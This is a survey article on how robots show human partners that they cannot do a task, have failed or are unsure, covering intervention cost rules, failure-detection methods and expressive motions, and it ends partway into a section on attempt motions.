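# How robots show human partners that they cannot do a task, have failed or are unsure

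## What a partner needs to know before stepping in

Robots that work beside people regularly run into things they cannot do, and researchers in human-robot interaction study how a robot can show this. The signal, called a cue, may be a movement, a gesture, a light, a number on a screen or a spoken sentence. The partner is the person who works with the robot, supervises it or teaches it. The partner can respond to a cue with an intervention, which means taking over, correcting the robot, helping it or stopping it.

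Picture a robot arm that reaches for a cup, closes its gripper and begins to lift. The cup is too heavy. The gripper stays where it is, and from across the table the robot looks like a machine that has simply stopped. What can an onlooker tell? Kwon, Huang and Dragan (2018), in *Expressing Robot Incapability*, used this scene and split the question into what the robot is trying to do and why it cannot do it. With a cup the "what" is fairly easy, because the reach already gives it away. The "why" is harder. The wrong answers that the researchers offered their participants are all sensible guesses: the arm has jammed or the battery is flat, the software has crashed, the robot does not know how to lift a cup, or it is waiting for permission. When people watched a robot merely repeat its failing movement, in five tasks of this kind, they ranked the true cause third out of five on average. (The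 remedy in the paper is to make the rest of the arm act out the lift that the gripper cannot perform.)

What a partner does depends on what they think the robot needs. A partner who suspects a flat battery looks for the charger, and one who thinks the robot is waiting for permission says yes and waits. Only a partner who thinks the cup is too heavy for the robot picks it up.

### Incapability, failure and uncertainty

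An incapability is a limit, such as too little strength or reach, that prevents the robot from completing a task however often it tries, so encouraging it to try again wastes time. The partner has to do the task or change it, for instance by pouring out half the water when a jug is too heavy for the robot to lift.

A failure is a single event in which the robot does not achieve its goal, though it might succeed next time. If a cup slips from a gripper that usually holds cups well, the partner needs to pick up the cup and wipe the table, and can then reasonably let the robot try again.

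Uncertainty is a lack of knowledge about the world, the instruction or the outcome of an action. In *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, a doctoral thesis on robots that plan from spoken or written requests, Quartey (2026) asks three closely matching questions: whether the robot understood what the user meant, whether its actions had the intended effects, and whether its internal picture of the world still matches reality. The partner often has the missing information, and "the red cup, not the blue one" may be all the help the robot needs. A partner who does not have the answer can still watch closely, with a hand near the stop button.

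These categories overlap in practice, since a robot might drop a cup because its arm is weak or because it misjudged where the handle was. But a cue that blurs them leaves the partner unsure how to help. If a robot displays a 10% chance of success, its arm could be too weak or glare could be hiding the cup from its camera. The partner should lift the cup in the first case and move the lamp in the second. Uncertainty about the outcome is greatest when success and failure are about equally likely, so a low chance of success doesn't mean high uncertainty. If the cup weighs twice what the arm can carry, for example, failure is certain.

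### When stepping in pays

Suppose that stepping in costs the partner c, counting time, effort and interruption, and that it prevents a loss L which follows if the robot fails unaided. Write p for the chance that it fails. Leaving the robot alone then costs pL on average, while stepping in costs c whatever the robot would have done. The partner should step in when pL is greater than c, which is to say when

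p > c/L.

If stepping in carries a loss of c = 2 and a failure carries a loss of L = 10, the partner should step in when the chance of failure is above 0.2. At a 10% chance, leaving the robot alone has an expected loss of 1, which is less than 2, so the partner should not intervene. At 50% the expected loss is 5, so the partner should. The threshold falls as accidents become more serious, so a slight suspicion is enough to justify intervening when a robot is carrying boiling water, but intervention is hardly ever justified when it is sorting socks.

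The rule assumes that the partner knows p, measures both costs on one scale and is risk-neutral. It also assumes that stepping in always works and that the partner cannot wait and decide later.

The condition so far assumes that stepping in always works. If the partner's attempt leads to the same loss with probability r, the expected loss from stepping in is c + rL, and the condition becomes p > r + c/L. With r = 0.3, the threshold in the example rises from 0.2 to 0.5. A partner who is no better at the task than the robot should never step in, even when the robot is very likely to fail.

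Without the assumption that the partner must step in now or never, waiting can be the better choice. Suppose the chance of failure is 0.3, which is above the threshold, but ten more seconds will show whether the robot can free itself. Stepping in at that point carries a penalty of 4 instead of 2. The average penalty is then 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 for waiting, against 2 for acting at once, so the partner should wait if the loss will still be avoidable in ten seconds. It usually will be for a vehicle stuck against a wall, but not for a cup sliding out of a gripper.

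A cue is useful only if it improves what the partner does. To do that, it has to move the partner's estimate of the chance of failure across the threshold for stepping in, here 0.2. If a robot is known to fail one time in ten, the partner will leave it alone by default. A cue that raises the estimate to 0.15 doesn't change that, but one that raises it to 0.4 does. If the robot fails half the time, a sensible partner steps in by default, so the useful cue is a sign of confidence that lowers the estimate below 0.2.

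The cue also has to come early enough for a person to react, which takes seconds. In *Mirror Eyes* (2025), 33 participants called out a stop command when they saw a robot making a mistake. On average, they gave the command after 10.3 seconds when the robot had ordinary display eyes and after 9.5 seconds when the designers added further information to the eyes. The 0.8-second difference helps only if the mistake would become irreversible in that time.

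Finally, the cue should show what help is needed, because this lowers both c and r. For example, a partner who knows the cup is too heavy for the robot can lift it right away, instead of suspecting a crash and restarting the software first.

Information can be lost at several points between the robot's internal state and the partner's action. Leusmann, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Uncertainty Loop of Human-Robot Interaction*, describe these points as a six-step loop. The robot is uncertain about the world and expresses this well or badly. The person may or may not understand the expression, has doubts of their own about what to do, and expresses those doubts. The robot then has to interpret them, and the loop starts again. The proposal is conceptual, with no experiment behind it, and it stretches the word "uncertainty" to cover abilities such as understanding a gesture,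 but it helps to locate a breakdown. For example, a designer should change a robot's shrug if nobody recognises it, but a better shrug will not help if everybody recognises it and still doesn't know what to do next.

The confidence that a neural network reports can differ widely from how often it is right, and making the two agree, which is called calibration, takes separate methods. Leusmann and colleagues' scheme therefore looks too optimistic in treating the robot's own uncertainty as the easy step, something that engineers can measure directly as the accuracy of a prediction.

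### Trusting, recognising and acting

Trust is an attitude, which researchers mostly measure with questionnaires, while reliance is behaviour, such as whether the partner leaves the robot to act or steps in. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on people who take advice from AI systems and distinguishes trust from reliance throughout. People can trust a system highly without ever checking it, and they can distrust one they have to use. Under the definition the review adopts, reliance is appropriate when people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Over-reliance means accepting incorrect advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice.

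The terms "over-reliance" and "under-reliance" come from research on advice, but they apply fairly well to robots. A partner over-relies on a robot by leaving it alone when it is about to fail, and under-relies on it by stopping it when it would have succeeded. A rise in trust scores doesn't show whether people make fewer of these errors, or which of the two they make.

Alerts can improve a robot's performance without a detectable change in people's trust, so measuring trust alone can miss the benefit. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) had 20 people supervise a real four-legged robot as it explored an outdoor site. The robot covered an average of 678 square metres with alerts timed by a learned policy, and 569 with no alerts. Trust ratings were 3.48 with the alerts and 3.35 without, a difference well within chance.

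Appropriate reliance requires a person to recognize when to rely on the robot and to act on that judgment. Most studies of robot cues test the first. In the study by Kwon and colleagues, participants watched videos of a robot, named its goal and the cause of its trouble, and rated how willing they would be to work with it. Their answers are good evidence about recognition and opinion, but they had no chance to help the robot, so the study doesn't show whether they would have helped in time.

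Legible motion lets an observer tell early which goal the robot is heading for. Ordinary planning software instead produces predictable motion, the short, efficient path that someone who already knows the goal would expect. If two cups stand side by side, the efficient path may not show which one the robot is reaching for until late, whereas a legible path swings out early towards the intended cup. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) describes a score for legibility that Anca Dragan and colleagues devised. It averages the probability that an observer would assign to the true goal over a movement of length T, weighting each moment t by T − t so that the early part counts most. The score assumes that the observer considers a goal less likely the longer the detour the robot would be making to reach it. Suppose that the path so far, plus the best way to finish,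 is 0.2 units longer than the shortest route to the left cup and 1.5 units longer than the shortest route to the right one. If both cups were equally likely at the start, the odds of left to right are e^−0.2 to e^−1.5, so the observer gives the left cup a 79% probability.

In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), a person and a robot steered an arm together. Legible motion let users see sooner that the robot had inferred the right goal, and they handed over control earlier and spent 27% less effort. The task took 12% longer (11.1 seconds instead of 9.9) because the legible motion included detours.

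*Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a less encouraging result. Sixty people each stood beside a robot arm as it made 64 attempts to place coloured shapes into holes, and pushed it onto the right course when they thought it needed correcting. Legible motion had no significant effect on how accurately they distinguished placements that needed correcting from those that did not. With only ten people in each condition, the study could have missed a modest benefit. Little benefit would also be unsurprising, because legible motion shows where the robot is heading, while much of what a partner needs to know is whether it will get there, as when the arm reaches for the heavy cup.

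The robot's record did change people's corrections in that experiment. Some participants worked with an arm that would have succeeded in 75% of trials if left alone, others with one that would have succeeded in 25%. People missed 11.3% of the necessary corrections with the poor robot, against 2.8% with the good one. With the good robot, they made unnecessary corrections in 9.8% of the trials that would have gone well, against 2.0% with the poor one. This is the opposite of what Wang and colleagues had predicted, and of what the cost rule would suggest, since people should be quicker to correct a robot that usually fails. They suspect that people hold a competent robot to a high standard and give an incompetent one the benefit of the doubt. Fatigue may also have contributed, since a participant with the poor robot faced 48 necessary corrections, each a physical push.

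### How people step in without designed cues

Supervisors often watch robots without any purpose-built signal, and their behaviour is the baseline against which a cue should be judged. In *Q-OIL*, a paper on training robots from human interventions, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people who already knew how to operate robots remotely. Each supervised a simulated arm through two camera views while it was still learning three handling tasks, and could take over at any moment with a hand-held controller. The recordings cover about 200,000 time steps, about 40,000 of them under human control.

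To judge the takeovers, the researchers trained a separate reference model on each task to estimate how close any situation was to success. By this measure, the quality of the robot's action at a given moment was almost the same whether or not people took over. But people tended to step in when progress had stalled, with the estimate flat or starting to fall just beforehand.

A simple rule based on this finding predicts a takeover when progress over the last few steps drops below a set level. It caught 61% of the intervention steps in held-out test data, compared with 45% for a rule based on the quality of single actions. The progress rule also raised many false positives, with a person intervening at only 17.5% of the steps it flagged. The set-up partly explains the result, because participants were there to intervene when they judged the robot unsuccessful or too slow, so stalls would be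 expected to matter.

The supervisors were only moderately helpful once they took control. Their action was better than the robot's in 51.8 to 69.9% of corrections, where a coin toss would give 50%. Teegavarapu and colleagues also scored whole takeovers, and 30.1% of them left the robot further from the goal. On average, an action taken during an intervention implied a route to the goal 3.16 times as long as the best one, compared with 1.91 times for ordinary demonstrations, in which a person performs the whole task. Rescuing a robot midway therefore seems to be harder than doing the job from the start. Some of these figures may understate how well the supervisors did, because they could have been pursuing a different but workable strategy, such as grasping from the other side. Even so, r in the cost rule is clearly not zero, and it must be large for some takeovers.

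A partner's experience also matters. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2025) tested 27 operators: 11 novices, 11 with some background in robotics and 5 who were experienced. Each watched the same four recordings of a tracked robot exploring simulated tunnels and could intervene once in each by placing a waypoint for the robot to drive to. The simulation stopped when they intervened, and the researchers later ran it forward to see what the waypoint would have achieved. They judged the timing of interventions against the moment when the robot had been stuck at a planned trouble spot for ten seconds.

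Novices stepped in significantly earlier than both other groups. They acted on plain signs, stepping in when the robot had stopped, was near a wall or had returned to a place it had already visited. Experienced operators waited because they knew the robot sometimes frees itself. One of them admitted after a run that waiting even longer would probably have let the robot correct itself. This is the cost rule's argument for waiting, but novices cannot apply it because they do not know how often the robot recovers.

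The early interventions did little good. Novices often pointed the robot in an unhelpful direction, in one case into the narrow tunnel that had caused the trouble, and the area it covered afterwards did not differ significantly from what it covered without help. The other two groups did improve on the robot alone. Yet the novices rated their confidence in their interventions at 7.0 out of 10, about the same as the experienced operators (6.8) and far above the middle group (4.2). These figures need some caution because only 19 people gave confidence ratings and there were only five experts. The timing analysis also treats 108 interventions as independent although each person supplied four, which makes the differences look more certain than they are.

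In one of the four tunnels, the robot met no serious obstacle for most of the run, but late on it chose a long passage it had already explored over a shorter, unexplored one. It kept moving, and only a few participants noticed. Supervisors who wait for a robot to stall will tend to miss one that makes steady progress towards the wrong result, so a deliberate cue is most useful in such cases. Participants in the outdoor study similarly watched mainly for the robot stopping, slowing down or retracing its path, and they valued alerts most when they were occupied with a second task.

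Most of the tunnel operators wanted help to begin with a request from the robot, and 25 of the 27 said they would help if it asked. Novices seemed to want this most, although the differences between groups were not significant.

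## How a robot estimates that it will fail

A robot bases every cue on an estimate of how likely it is to fail, so its partner can't learn more from the cue than the estimate contains. If the robot computes the same 30% chance of failure when it is about to drop a cup as when it has a firm grip, no light, gesture or sentence based on that number will help the partner tell the two situations apart.

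### Force and blocked movement

The simplest estimates come from mechanics. A robot can calculate from the lengths of its links and the range of its joints whether any posture would put its gripper at a cup. If none would, the robot can determine before moving its arm that it will fail. Given an object's mass, it can also calculate whether its motors are strong enough to hold it. Holding a mass m at a horizontal distance d from a joint takes a torque of mgd, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. A shoulder motor with 24 newton-metres of torque to spare can therefore hold about 3 kg at 0.8 metres, or about 6 kg at half that distance.

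A robot usually doesn't know how heavy a cup is until it tries to lift it. Suppose its controller commands the gripper to rise ten centimetres, but the joint sensors register no movement and the motor current, which indicates torque, stays at its maximum. These readings are strong evidence of a physical limit, but a heavy cup, a cup stuck to the table or a jammed elbow could cause them. To narrow down the cause, the robot can let go of the cup and raise its arm again. If the arm moves freely, the elbow isn't jammed.

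Force readings are less useful when the gripper misses the cup or carries the wrong one without difficulty. For these failures, the estimate has to come from the software that chooses the robot's movements.

### Disagreement among predicted actions

One method is to train several neural networks on the same data from different random starting points. The networks predict nearly the same movement where the data make the right one clear, and their predictions tend to diverge elsewhere. In *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification*, Thompson, Koe and colleagues (2025) used five networks to steer a surgical robot that pulls soft tissue into a target shape. They trained the networks only in simulation, on a box-shaped object, and then tested the robot on chicken and beef.

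The change in disagreement after the first movement separated successes from failures, because disagreement fell further in runs that succeeded. The amount of disagreement hardly separated them. The researchers used 30 trials to set thresholds on the change, then ran 40 more in which a person took over by remote control and finished the task whenever the robot asked.

Without help, the robot would have failed in 21 of the 40 trials. A threshold on the predicted position detected 19 of these failures, but also raised false alarms in four of the 19 trials that would have succeeded. The robot and operator together succeeded in 95% of trials, compared with 47.5% for the robot alone. Much of that gain comes from the operator's skill, and a robot that always asked for help might have done as well. The threshold's main contribution was to let the robot work unaided in 15 of the 19 trials it could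 complete alone. It did not transfer well to a two-armed task, where it triggered a request for help in seven of ten trials and only one needed it.

### Conformal prediction

Thompson and colleagues picked their threshold using error rates on past trials, which guarantee nothing about the next trial. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that sets the threshold so that the error rate has a guaranteed limit, however poor the raw scores are. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applies it to robots that plan with a language model, in a system called KnowNo.

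Suppose a user tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter. KnowNo uses a language model to write four possible next steps, then adds a fifth option, "none of these". The model assigns each option a probability, as if answering a multiple-choice question. Those probabilities may be badly off, so beforehand the designers collect example situations for which they know the right answer. They score each example as 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the right answer, so a high score means that probability was low.

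With 19 examples and an error rate of 10%, the threshold is the score at position

⌈(19 + 1) × (1 − 0.1)⌉ = 18,

counting from the smallest. Say the 18th smallest score is 0.75. The robot then keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. If the plastic bowl gets 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.30, both survive and the robot asks which one the user meant. If they get 0.85 and 0.08, only the plastic bowl survives and the robot goes ahead.

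The guarantee follows from ranking the scores. The right option in a new situation also has a score, which the robot cannot see. If the new situation comes from the same source as the 19 examples, this score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when ranked with theirs. In 18 of those places it is no higher than the threshold, so the robot keeps the right option at least 90% of the time.

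The 90% guarantee is an average over all situations, including those in which the robot asks for help. For example, a robot given 100 instructions might ask about 50 of them, always with the right option on its list, and act alone on the other 50, getting ten wrong. This meets the guarantee, even though the robot is right only 80% of the time when it acts alone.

The guaranteed rate is also an average over possible sets of examples. With only 19 examples, about one set in twelve would give a threshold that keeps the right option less than 80% of the time. Ren and colleagues used 400 examples and a slightly stricter threshold, so they could be 99% confident that their set would meet the target.

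The guarantee covers only whether the right option is on the list. For the task to succeed, the person must also choose correctly when asked, and the robot must be able to carry out the step. If a robot correctly chooses the plastic bowl but then drops it, the task fails even though the guarantee holds.

KnowNo's guarantee may not hold when new situations differ systematically from the examples, for instance when the robot moves to a kitchen with unfamiliar objects. Plans with several steps cause a similar problem, since each action changes what the robot sees next. KnowNo handles these plans by scoring each whole sequence by the lowest probability the model assigned to any correct step. In simulation and on physical robots, it needed 10 to 24% less help than the methods Ren and colleagues compared it with.

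### Detectors for vision-language-action models

Many newer robots use a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a verbal instruction into movements. The model has no short list of options for KnowNo to narrow down, and its errors often build up as the gripper drifts off target.

Some of these models represent a movement as a string of tokens, small units of code, and compute a probability distribution for each one. A distribution spread over many tokens indicates uncertainty. For *INSIGHT*, Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025) calculated four measures of uncertainty for every token and trained a small network to recognise the patterns that occur when the robot is having trouble. An expert had labelled each step of the training runs by whether the robot's action advanced the task.

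The researchers tested the detector on a physical arm in a toy kitchen, with tasks such as lifting a carrot and putting a pot in the sink. It flagged 78% of the steps that needed help, and 80% of its flags were correct. When the researchers moved the objects or brought in unfamiliar ones, it flagged only 43% of such steps. In failed runs, the first flag came on average at step 5.6 of about 15, but the researchers did not mark when each failure became unavoidable, so it is unknown how much usable warning the flags gave.

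Karli and colleagues also tried a conformal threshold on the average uncertainty of each step, set to miss at most 20% of the steps that needed help. It caught 82% of them, meeting the 80% target, but only 32% of the steps it flagged needed help. When the uncertainty score is a weak predictor, a threshold can limit misses only by raising many false alarms. With the objects rearranged, the threshold caught 75%, below the target.

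Other models generate continuous movements without token probabilities. A designer can draw several movements from such a model and compare them, but they may differ only because there are several good ways to grasp a cup. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Lee and Har, 2026) holds the model's randomness fixed and compares its movement with those of four copies whose weights have small random changes.

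In 6,000 simulated runs with changed positions, scenery or objects, a failed run had a higher disagreement score than a successful one about 87% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The first alarm came on average 56% of the way through a failed run. The figure was 86% on a physical arm that had learned to pick up a green cup and was tested with a black one. A check of how unfamiliar the model's internal representation looked reached 95%. The physical test had only 20 failures, and Lee and Har computed the scores afterwards from recordings. The method needs no training but does need tuning. On the physical arm, weight changes three times the best size made the score less accurate than chance, and finding the best size required ten recorded failures.

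Lee and Har used only successful runs to set their alarm threshold with the conformal rule. This limits false alarms in familiar conditions but does not guarantee a limit on missed failures. In the physical test, they had 20 successful runs and a 5% error rate, so the threshold was the highest of the 20 scores. One unusual run could therefore have set it too high for failures to trigger the alarm.

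A third approach is to train a probe, a small network that takes the larger model's internal activity as its input. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, trained theirs on the moments before a failure, on the theory that activity recorded afterwards only shows what a failed run looks like. They counted a detection only if the alarm came no later than the start of the failure. (A commercial AI model fixed that moment by watching the videos, so its mistakes carry over into the results.)

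On a physical robot, the probe caught 48% of failures in time on familiar tasks and 26% on unfamiliar ones. These figures are averages over settings that allow false alarms in 0 to 40% of successful runs. Random alarms would average about 20%, so the probe was of little use on unfamiliar physical tasks.

More usefully, Podolinsky and colleagues' method guarantees both a maximum rate of false alarms and a minimum share of failures caught in time. If the data cannot support both guarantees, the method returns no threshold, which happened in four to seven of 14 simulated tests, depending on the target. When it did return one, both limits held on familiar tasks, but on unfamiliar tasks the false-alarm limit held in only 40 to 86% of cases.

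With both limits in hand, a designer can work out what an alarm means. If the robot fails in a share π of its runs, and the detector catches a share β of failures and raises false alarms in a share α of successes, the chance that an alarm is real is

πβ / (πβ + (1 − π)α).

For a robot that fails one time in ten, with β = 0.6 and α = 0.15, this comes to 31%, so about two in three alarms are false. In the earlier example, stepping in is worthwhile when the chance of failure is above 20%, so the alarm is still worth acting on, at least until repeated false alarms make the partner less attentive.

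Collecting failures to train on is costly and can be dangerous. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by combining two signals that need only successful runs. The first measures how far the model's internal activity is from anything in its training data. The second measures whether each new plan matches the part of the previous plan that the robot has not yet carried out.

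The study tested the detector on six physical tasks with two models. With one model, the detector caught 96% of failures on a drawer task and raised false alarms in 7% of successes. On a precise block-handling task, it caught 52% of failures with no false alarms for the same model, and 82% with 14% false alarms for the other. Each task had only about 80 runs, and 20 of those were used to set the threshold, so the false-alarm rates are rough. The study's timing measure combines speed with precision and can't be converted into seconds of warning.

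All four detectors have run on data from physical robots, but none of the four studies measured how a partner responds to the alarms. The surgical operator did respond to the requests, but Thompson and colleagues did not test whether the requests improved the operator's own judgement of when to take over.

### What one number hides

A single probability of success, like the 10% display described earlier, doesn't show whether the uncertainty comes from the instruction, the object or the robot's own skill. Quartey argues that the robot should respond to these by asking the user a question, looking at the scene again or switching to a different skill, respectively. Most of the detectors above don't distinguish these sources. *INSIGHT*, for example, computes four measures per token and reduces them to one decision about whether to ask for help or carry on.

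Podolinsky and colleagues' probe predicts the type of failure, such as a bad grasp or a bad placement. But on unfamiliar tasks with the physical robot, its top prediction was only 8% more accurate, in relative terms, than always predicting the most common type.

A robot that keeps separate confidence estimates for the instruction, the object and the skill needs a way to combine them. If each is 90%, multiplying them gives 73%, which is correct only if the three can go wrong independently. Quartey points out that one mistaken object can corrupt all three at once. If the three were always right or wrong together, the combined figure would be 90%, and their agreement would not be further evidence that the robot had the right object.

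### The confident failure

Sometimes a robot is wrong but its estimate doesn't show it. Seligmann and colleagues say their detector can miss a robot that ignores the instruction or one that confidently stops partway through a task. In both cases, every signal the detector uses can be normal: the movements are smooth, successive plans agree, and the scene looks like the training data.

In Lee and Har's simulations, the signal that a robot will fail was sometimes weak. When they moved the objects in one group of tasks to new positions, the robot failed in 79% of runs. Comparing several sampled movements distinguished these failures from the successes no better than a coin toss, and altering the weights scored 64%. In a run from another group, the robot picked up a bowl correctly but set it down where the plate had stood during training. The alarm went off before the bowl came down. Without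 it, the robot would have looked competent to a partner while putting the bowl in the wrong place.

A missed failure is also harder to notice because the partner, having received no warning, has reason to relax. With the detector that catches 60% of failures, the absence of a warning lowers the estimated chance of failure from 10% to 5%. This lower estimate is reasonable on average, but the failures the detector misses may cluster in particular situations, such as a rearranged kitchen, where the partner should give less weight to the absence of a warning.

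Seligmann and colleagues suggest adding a separate model that uses the camera images to check whether the robot is doing what the user asked. Such models are slow and can also misinterpret a scene. If the added model misses the error too, the robot gives no cue, and the partner has to notice where the bowl is going.

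## Motions that show what the robot is trying and cannot do

A robot that has worked out that it is stuck still has to tell its partner, and movement is the only means of doing so that every robot has. The simplest response is to stop, but then the partner has to guess what is wrong, as with the heavy cup. Designers have therefore looked for movements that reveal more, at first by having the robot try again where its partner can see it.

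### Repeating the failed action

Nicolescu and Mataric (2001), in *Learning and interacting in human-robot domains*, described a mobile robot that learned tasks from a person and could later seek that person's help without an explicit message when something went wrong. If a gate was blocked or it could not pick up an object, the robot kept repeating the failing action so that someone watching could see what it was trying to do and help.

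A robot that keeps reaching for a cup shows that it has power and working software, and it is evidently trying to do something with the cup. But the repetition doesn't show why the reach keeps failing, and people are poor at guessing the reason.

In *Reasons People Want Explanations After Unrecoverable Pre-Handover Failures*, Han and Yanco (2020) analysed an online experiment in which 372 people watched a video of a two-armed Baxter robot. Someone had asked the robot to hand over a cup, but the viewers did not know that the cup was slightly out of reach. Depending on the version, the robot did nothing, turned its head towards the cup, or turned its head and repeatedly moved its arm towards the cup. In half of the versions, it also shook its head.

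Viewers wanted an explanation whichever version they saw. They found the purpose of the arm movement unclear and took the headshake for disobedience. 43 people said they wanted an explanation so that they could fix the robot or get it fixed, although it only needed somebody to slide the cup a little closer. The main report on the experiment, *The Need for Verbal Robot Explanations*, concludes that arm movement and gaze alone may not give people enough information to understand the robot fully.

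### Moving back and forth at an obstacle

A cleaning robot blocked by a chair has a similar problem. In *Making a Mobile Robot to Express its Mind by Motion Overlap*, Kobayashi and Yamada (2009) based their solution on how people behave, since someone who hovers nervously in front of a closed door with their arms full hardly needs to ask for help. They reasoned that a robot rocking back and forth in front of an obstacle should be just as easy to understand, without added lights or speakers. They decided against speech because a robot that cannot identify the obstacle can only repeat the same sentence, which irritates people.

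In one experiment, a small wheeled robot pretended to sweep an area of 40 by 30 centimetres that contained two paper cups. Seventeen people each watched three trials and were told to help the robot if it needed help. When it met an obstacle, the robot rocked 10 millimetres back and forth, sounded a buzzer or blinked a light, using one signal per trial in random order. Nine people moved a cup after the rocking, five after the buzzer and four after the light. The overall difference among the three signals was statistically significant, but the separate comparisons of rocking with the buzzer and with the light were not.

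This study measured participants' interventions, which most studies of robot motion do not. The participants sat within reach of the robot and could solve its problem by hand.

The experiment is poor evidence that a newcomer will understand the rocking, because the movement worked better than the buzzer or the light only in later trials. None of the five people who saw the rocking in their first trial moved a cup, compared with two of the six who heard the buzzer and two of the six who saw the light. In later trials, nine of 12 people responded to the rocking.

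None of the five people who began with the rocking helped in any trial, whatever the signal. Eight of the 17 participants never helped, and if the order had made no difference, the chance of finding all five among those eight would be about 1 in 110. The pattern could still be a fluke, since nobody predicted it beforehand. But rocking in front of an obstacle may look like ordinary manoeuvring, whereas a buzzer is obviously a signal. The robot also gave its first signal in each trial at a wall, where nobody could help it.

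### Animated reactions to failure

Film animators have had to show what a character is thinking through movement alone. *Expressing Thought* (Takayama, Dooley and Ju, 2011) applied their techniques to the PR2, a robot with two arms on a wheeled base. Doug Dooley, an animator at Pixar, made clips of it opening a door, delivering a drink, showing a person into a room and asking for help to plug itself in. In some versions, the robot raised its torso slightly and rolled away briskly after succeeding, or lowered its torso and rolled away slowly after failing.

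The researchers showed the clips online to 273 people, who rated the robot on seven-point scales. The average score for intelligence and competence was 4.72 when the robot reacted and 3.86 when it did not. Success at the task made almost the same difference, with an average of 4.74 when the robot succeeded and 3.86 when it failed. The reaction did not significantly change other ratings, such as how safe or approachable the robot seemed.

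A robot that slumps shows its partner that it has detected the failure. But the slump does not show the cause, because it looks the same whether the door is locked or the handle is too high. The study did not test whether viewers understood the failures better. The higher rating may not help a supervisor, because someone who thinks a failing robot is smart may watch it less closely.

In some clips, the robot also showed forethought, such as looking over the door handle before reaching for it. Viewers of these clips felt surer that they knew what the robot was trying to do (5.69 against 5.20 without forethought), but their descriptions were not significantly more accurate. Accuracy depended far more on the scene. Viewers mentioned the right action in 84% of descriptions of the door task, compared with 29% for the scene where the robot showed a person into the room. A designer who only asks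 people whether a motion is clear could therefore overestimate how well they understand it.

The animations ignored some of the PR2's physical limits, such as how fast its torso can move up and down. Torso movement expressed much of the happiness and disappointment, so the physical robot might not be able to reproduce the reactions that viewers saw. *Animation Techniques in Human-Robot Interaction User Studies* (2018), a review of 27 articles, found that these techniques help people understand a robot's intentions and state. It also called for longer studies and for tests that combine animation with other cues.

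### Acting out the blocked movement

Designers have to animate each reaction by hand, and a robot can get stuck in more ways than they will animate. Kwon and colleagues developed a method that lets the robot compute an attempt motion to suit the task, which is a movement that imitates the task once the robot can make no more progress. People move similarly when they try to lift a table that is too heavy. Their hands stay on the edge while their elbows and shoulders rise.

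The robot finds this movement by solving an optimisation problem. A configuration lists the robot's joint angles and, if its base can move, the position of the base. A trajectory ξ is a series of configurations, from ξ_0 to ξ_T. The function φ_ee takes a configuration and gives the pose (position and orientation) of the end-effector, which here is the gripper.

To complete the task, the gripper would have to reach the pose x_d, for example 10 cm above the table with the cup in its grip. It cannot get beyond x_f, the pose in which it first grasps the cup. Starting from there, the robot looks for the trajectory that minimises

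c(ξ; x_f, x_d) + (1/λ) Σ ‖ξ_{t+1} − ξ_t‖²,

where the sum runs from t = 0 to T − 1. It must also avoid collisions and satisfy

φ_ee(ξ_t) = x_f for every t from 0 to T.

The cost c measures how much the attempt differs from the movement the robot would have made if the cup had been light enough. The sum adds the squared changes between consecutive configurations, so jerky movements make it large. It also grows with the size of the movement. A total change of D spread evenly over T steps contributes D²/T, so doubling D quadruples the sum. This smoothness term has a weight of 1/λ, and Kwon and colleagues used λ = 20 for the motions in their user studies.

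The condition on φ_ee keeps the gripper exactly where it got stuck, so the arm needs extra joints. Because a gripper's pose takes six numbers to describe, three for position and three for orientation, an arm with exactly six joints generally cannot move without moving its gripper. The simulated PR2 in the study has seven joints in each arm, so its elbow can swing while the gripper stays still, and its base can also roll. Many industrial arms have six joints and a fixed base. A designer would have to relax the condition to use the method on one of these arms, perhaps by letting the gripper tilt.

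Even a seven-jointed arm has little freedom to move when it is stretched out straight, because its elbow cannot shift position. This would be a problem for a robot reaching toward the out-of-reach cup in the video that Han and Yanco studied.

### Which movement the arm should imitate

Kwon and colleagues tried three versions of the cost c. Each uses a measure of difference, d, to compare the change the robot makes between the start and end of the attempt with the change it should imitate. The smoothness term determines the path between start and end.

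One version imitates the change in joint angles:

c_q = d(ξ_T − ξ_0, q_d − ξ_0),

where q_d is the configuration closest to ξ_0 that would put the gripper at x_d. With the heavy cup, this made the elbow sink. Joint angles only determine how parts of the arm move relative to each other. If the gripper would normally rise relative to the elbow, the same change of angles pushes the elbow down when the gripper cannot move. When the robot tried to push an immovable shelf, its body backed away for the same reason, and it looked as if it might be pulling.

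Another version uses positions in space. Write φ′_b(q) for the position of a body point b, such as the elbow or shoulder, in configuration q. Each point imitates the change in position that it would have made itself in a successful attempt:

c_b = Σ_b d(φ′_b(ξ_T) − φ′_b(ξ_0), φ′_b(q_d) − φ′_b(ξ_0)).

This worked for lifting the cup, but the robot swung to the left when it tried to push the shelf. In a successful push, the arm straightens, which draws the elbow inwards from the right. The optimisation exaggerated this sideways shift, even though it is irrelevant to the purpose of pushing.

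The version that worked best makes the other body points imitate the gripper:

c_ee = Σ_b d(φ′_b(ξ_T) − φ′_b(ξ_0), x′_d − x′_f),

where x′_d and x′_f are the positions in the poses x_d and x_f. The elbow now rises because the gripper should have risen. In the push, the elbow, shoulder and base all press forward because the gripper should have gone forward. An onlooker knows a lift or a push mainly by the direction in which the hand goes, and this cost gives that direction to the parts that can still move.

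The same cost also produced sensible movements for opening a locked cabinet, turning a locked door handle and pushing a shelf sideways. However, the researchers chose it over the other two costs based on their own judgement of the lifting and pushing movements. Their user studies did not compare the three.

### Direction against size

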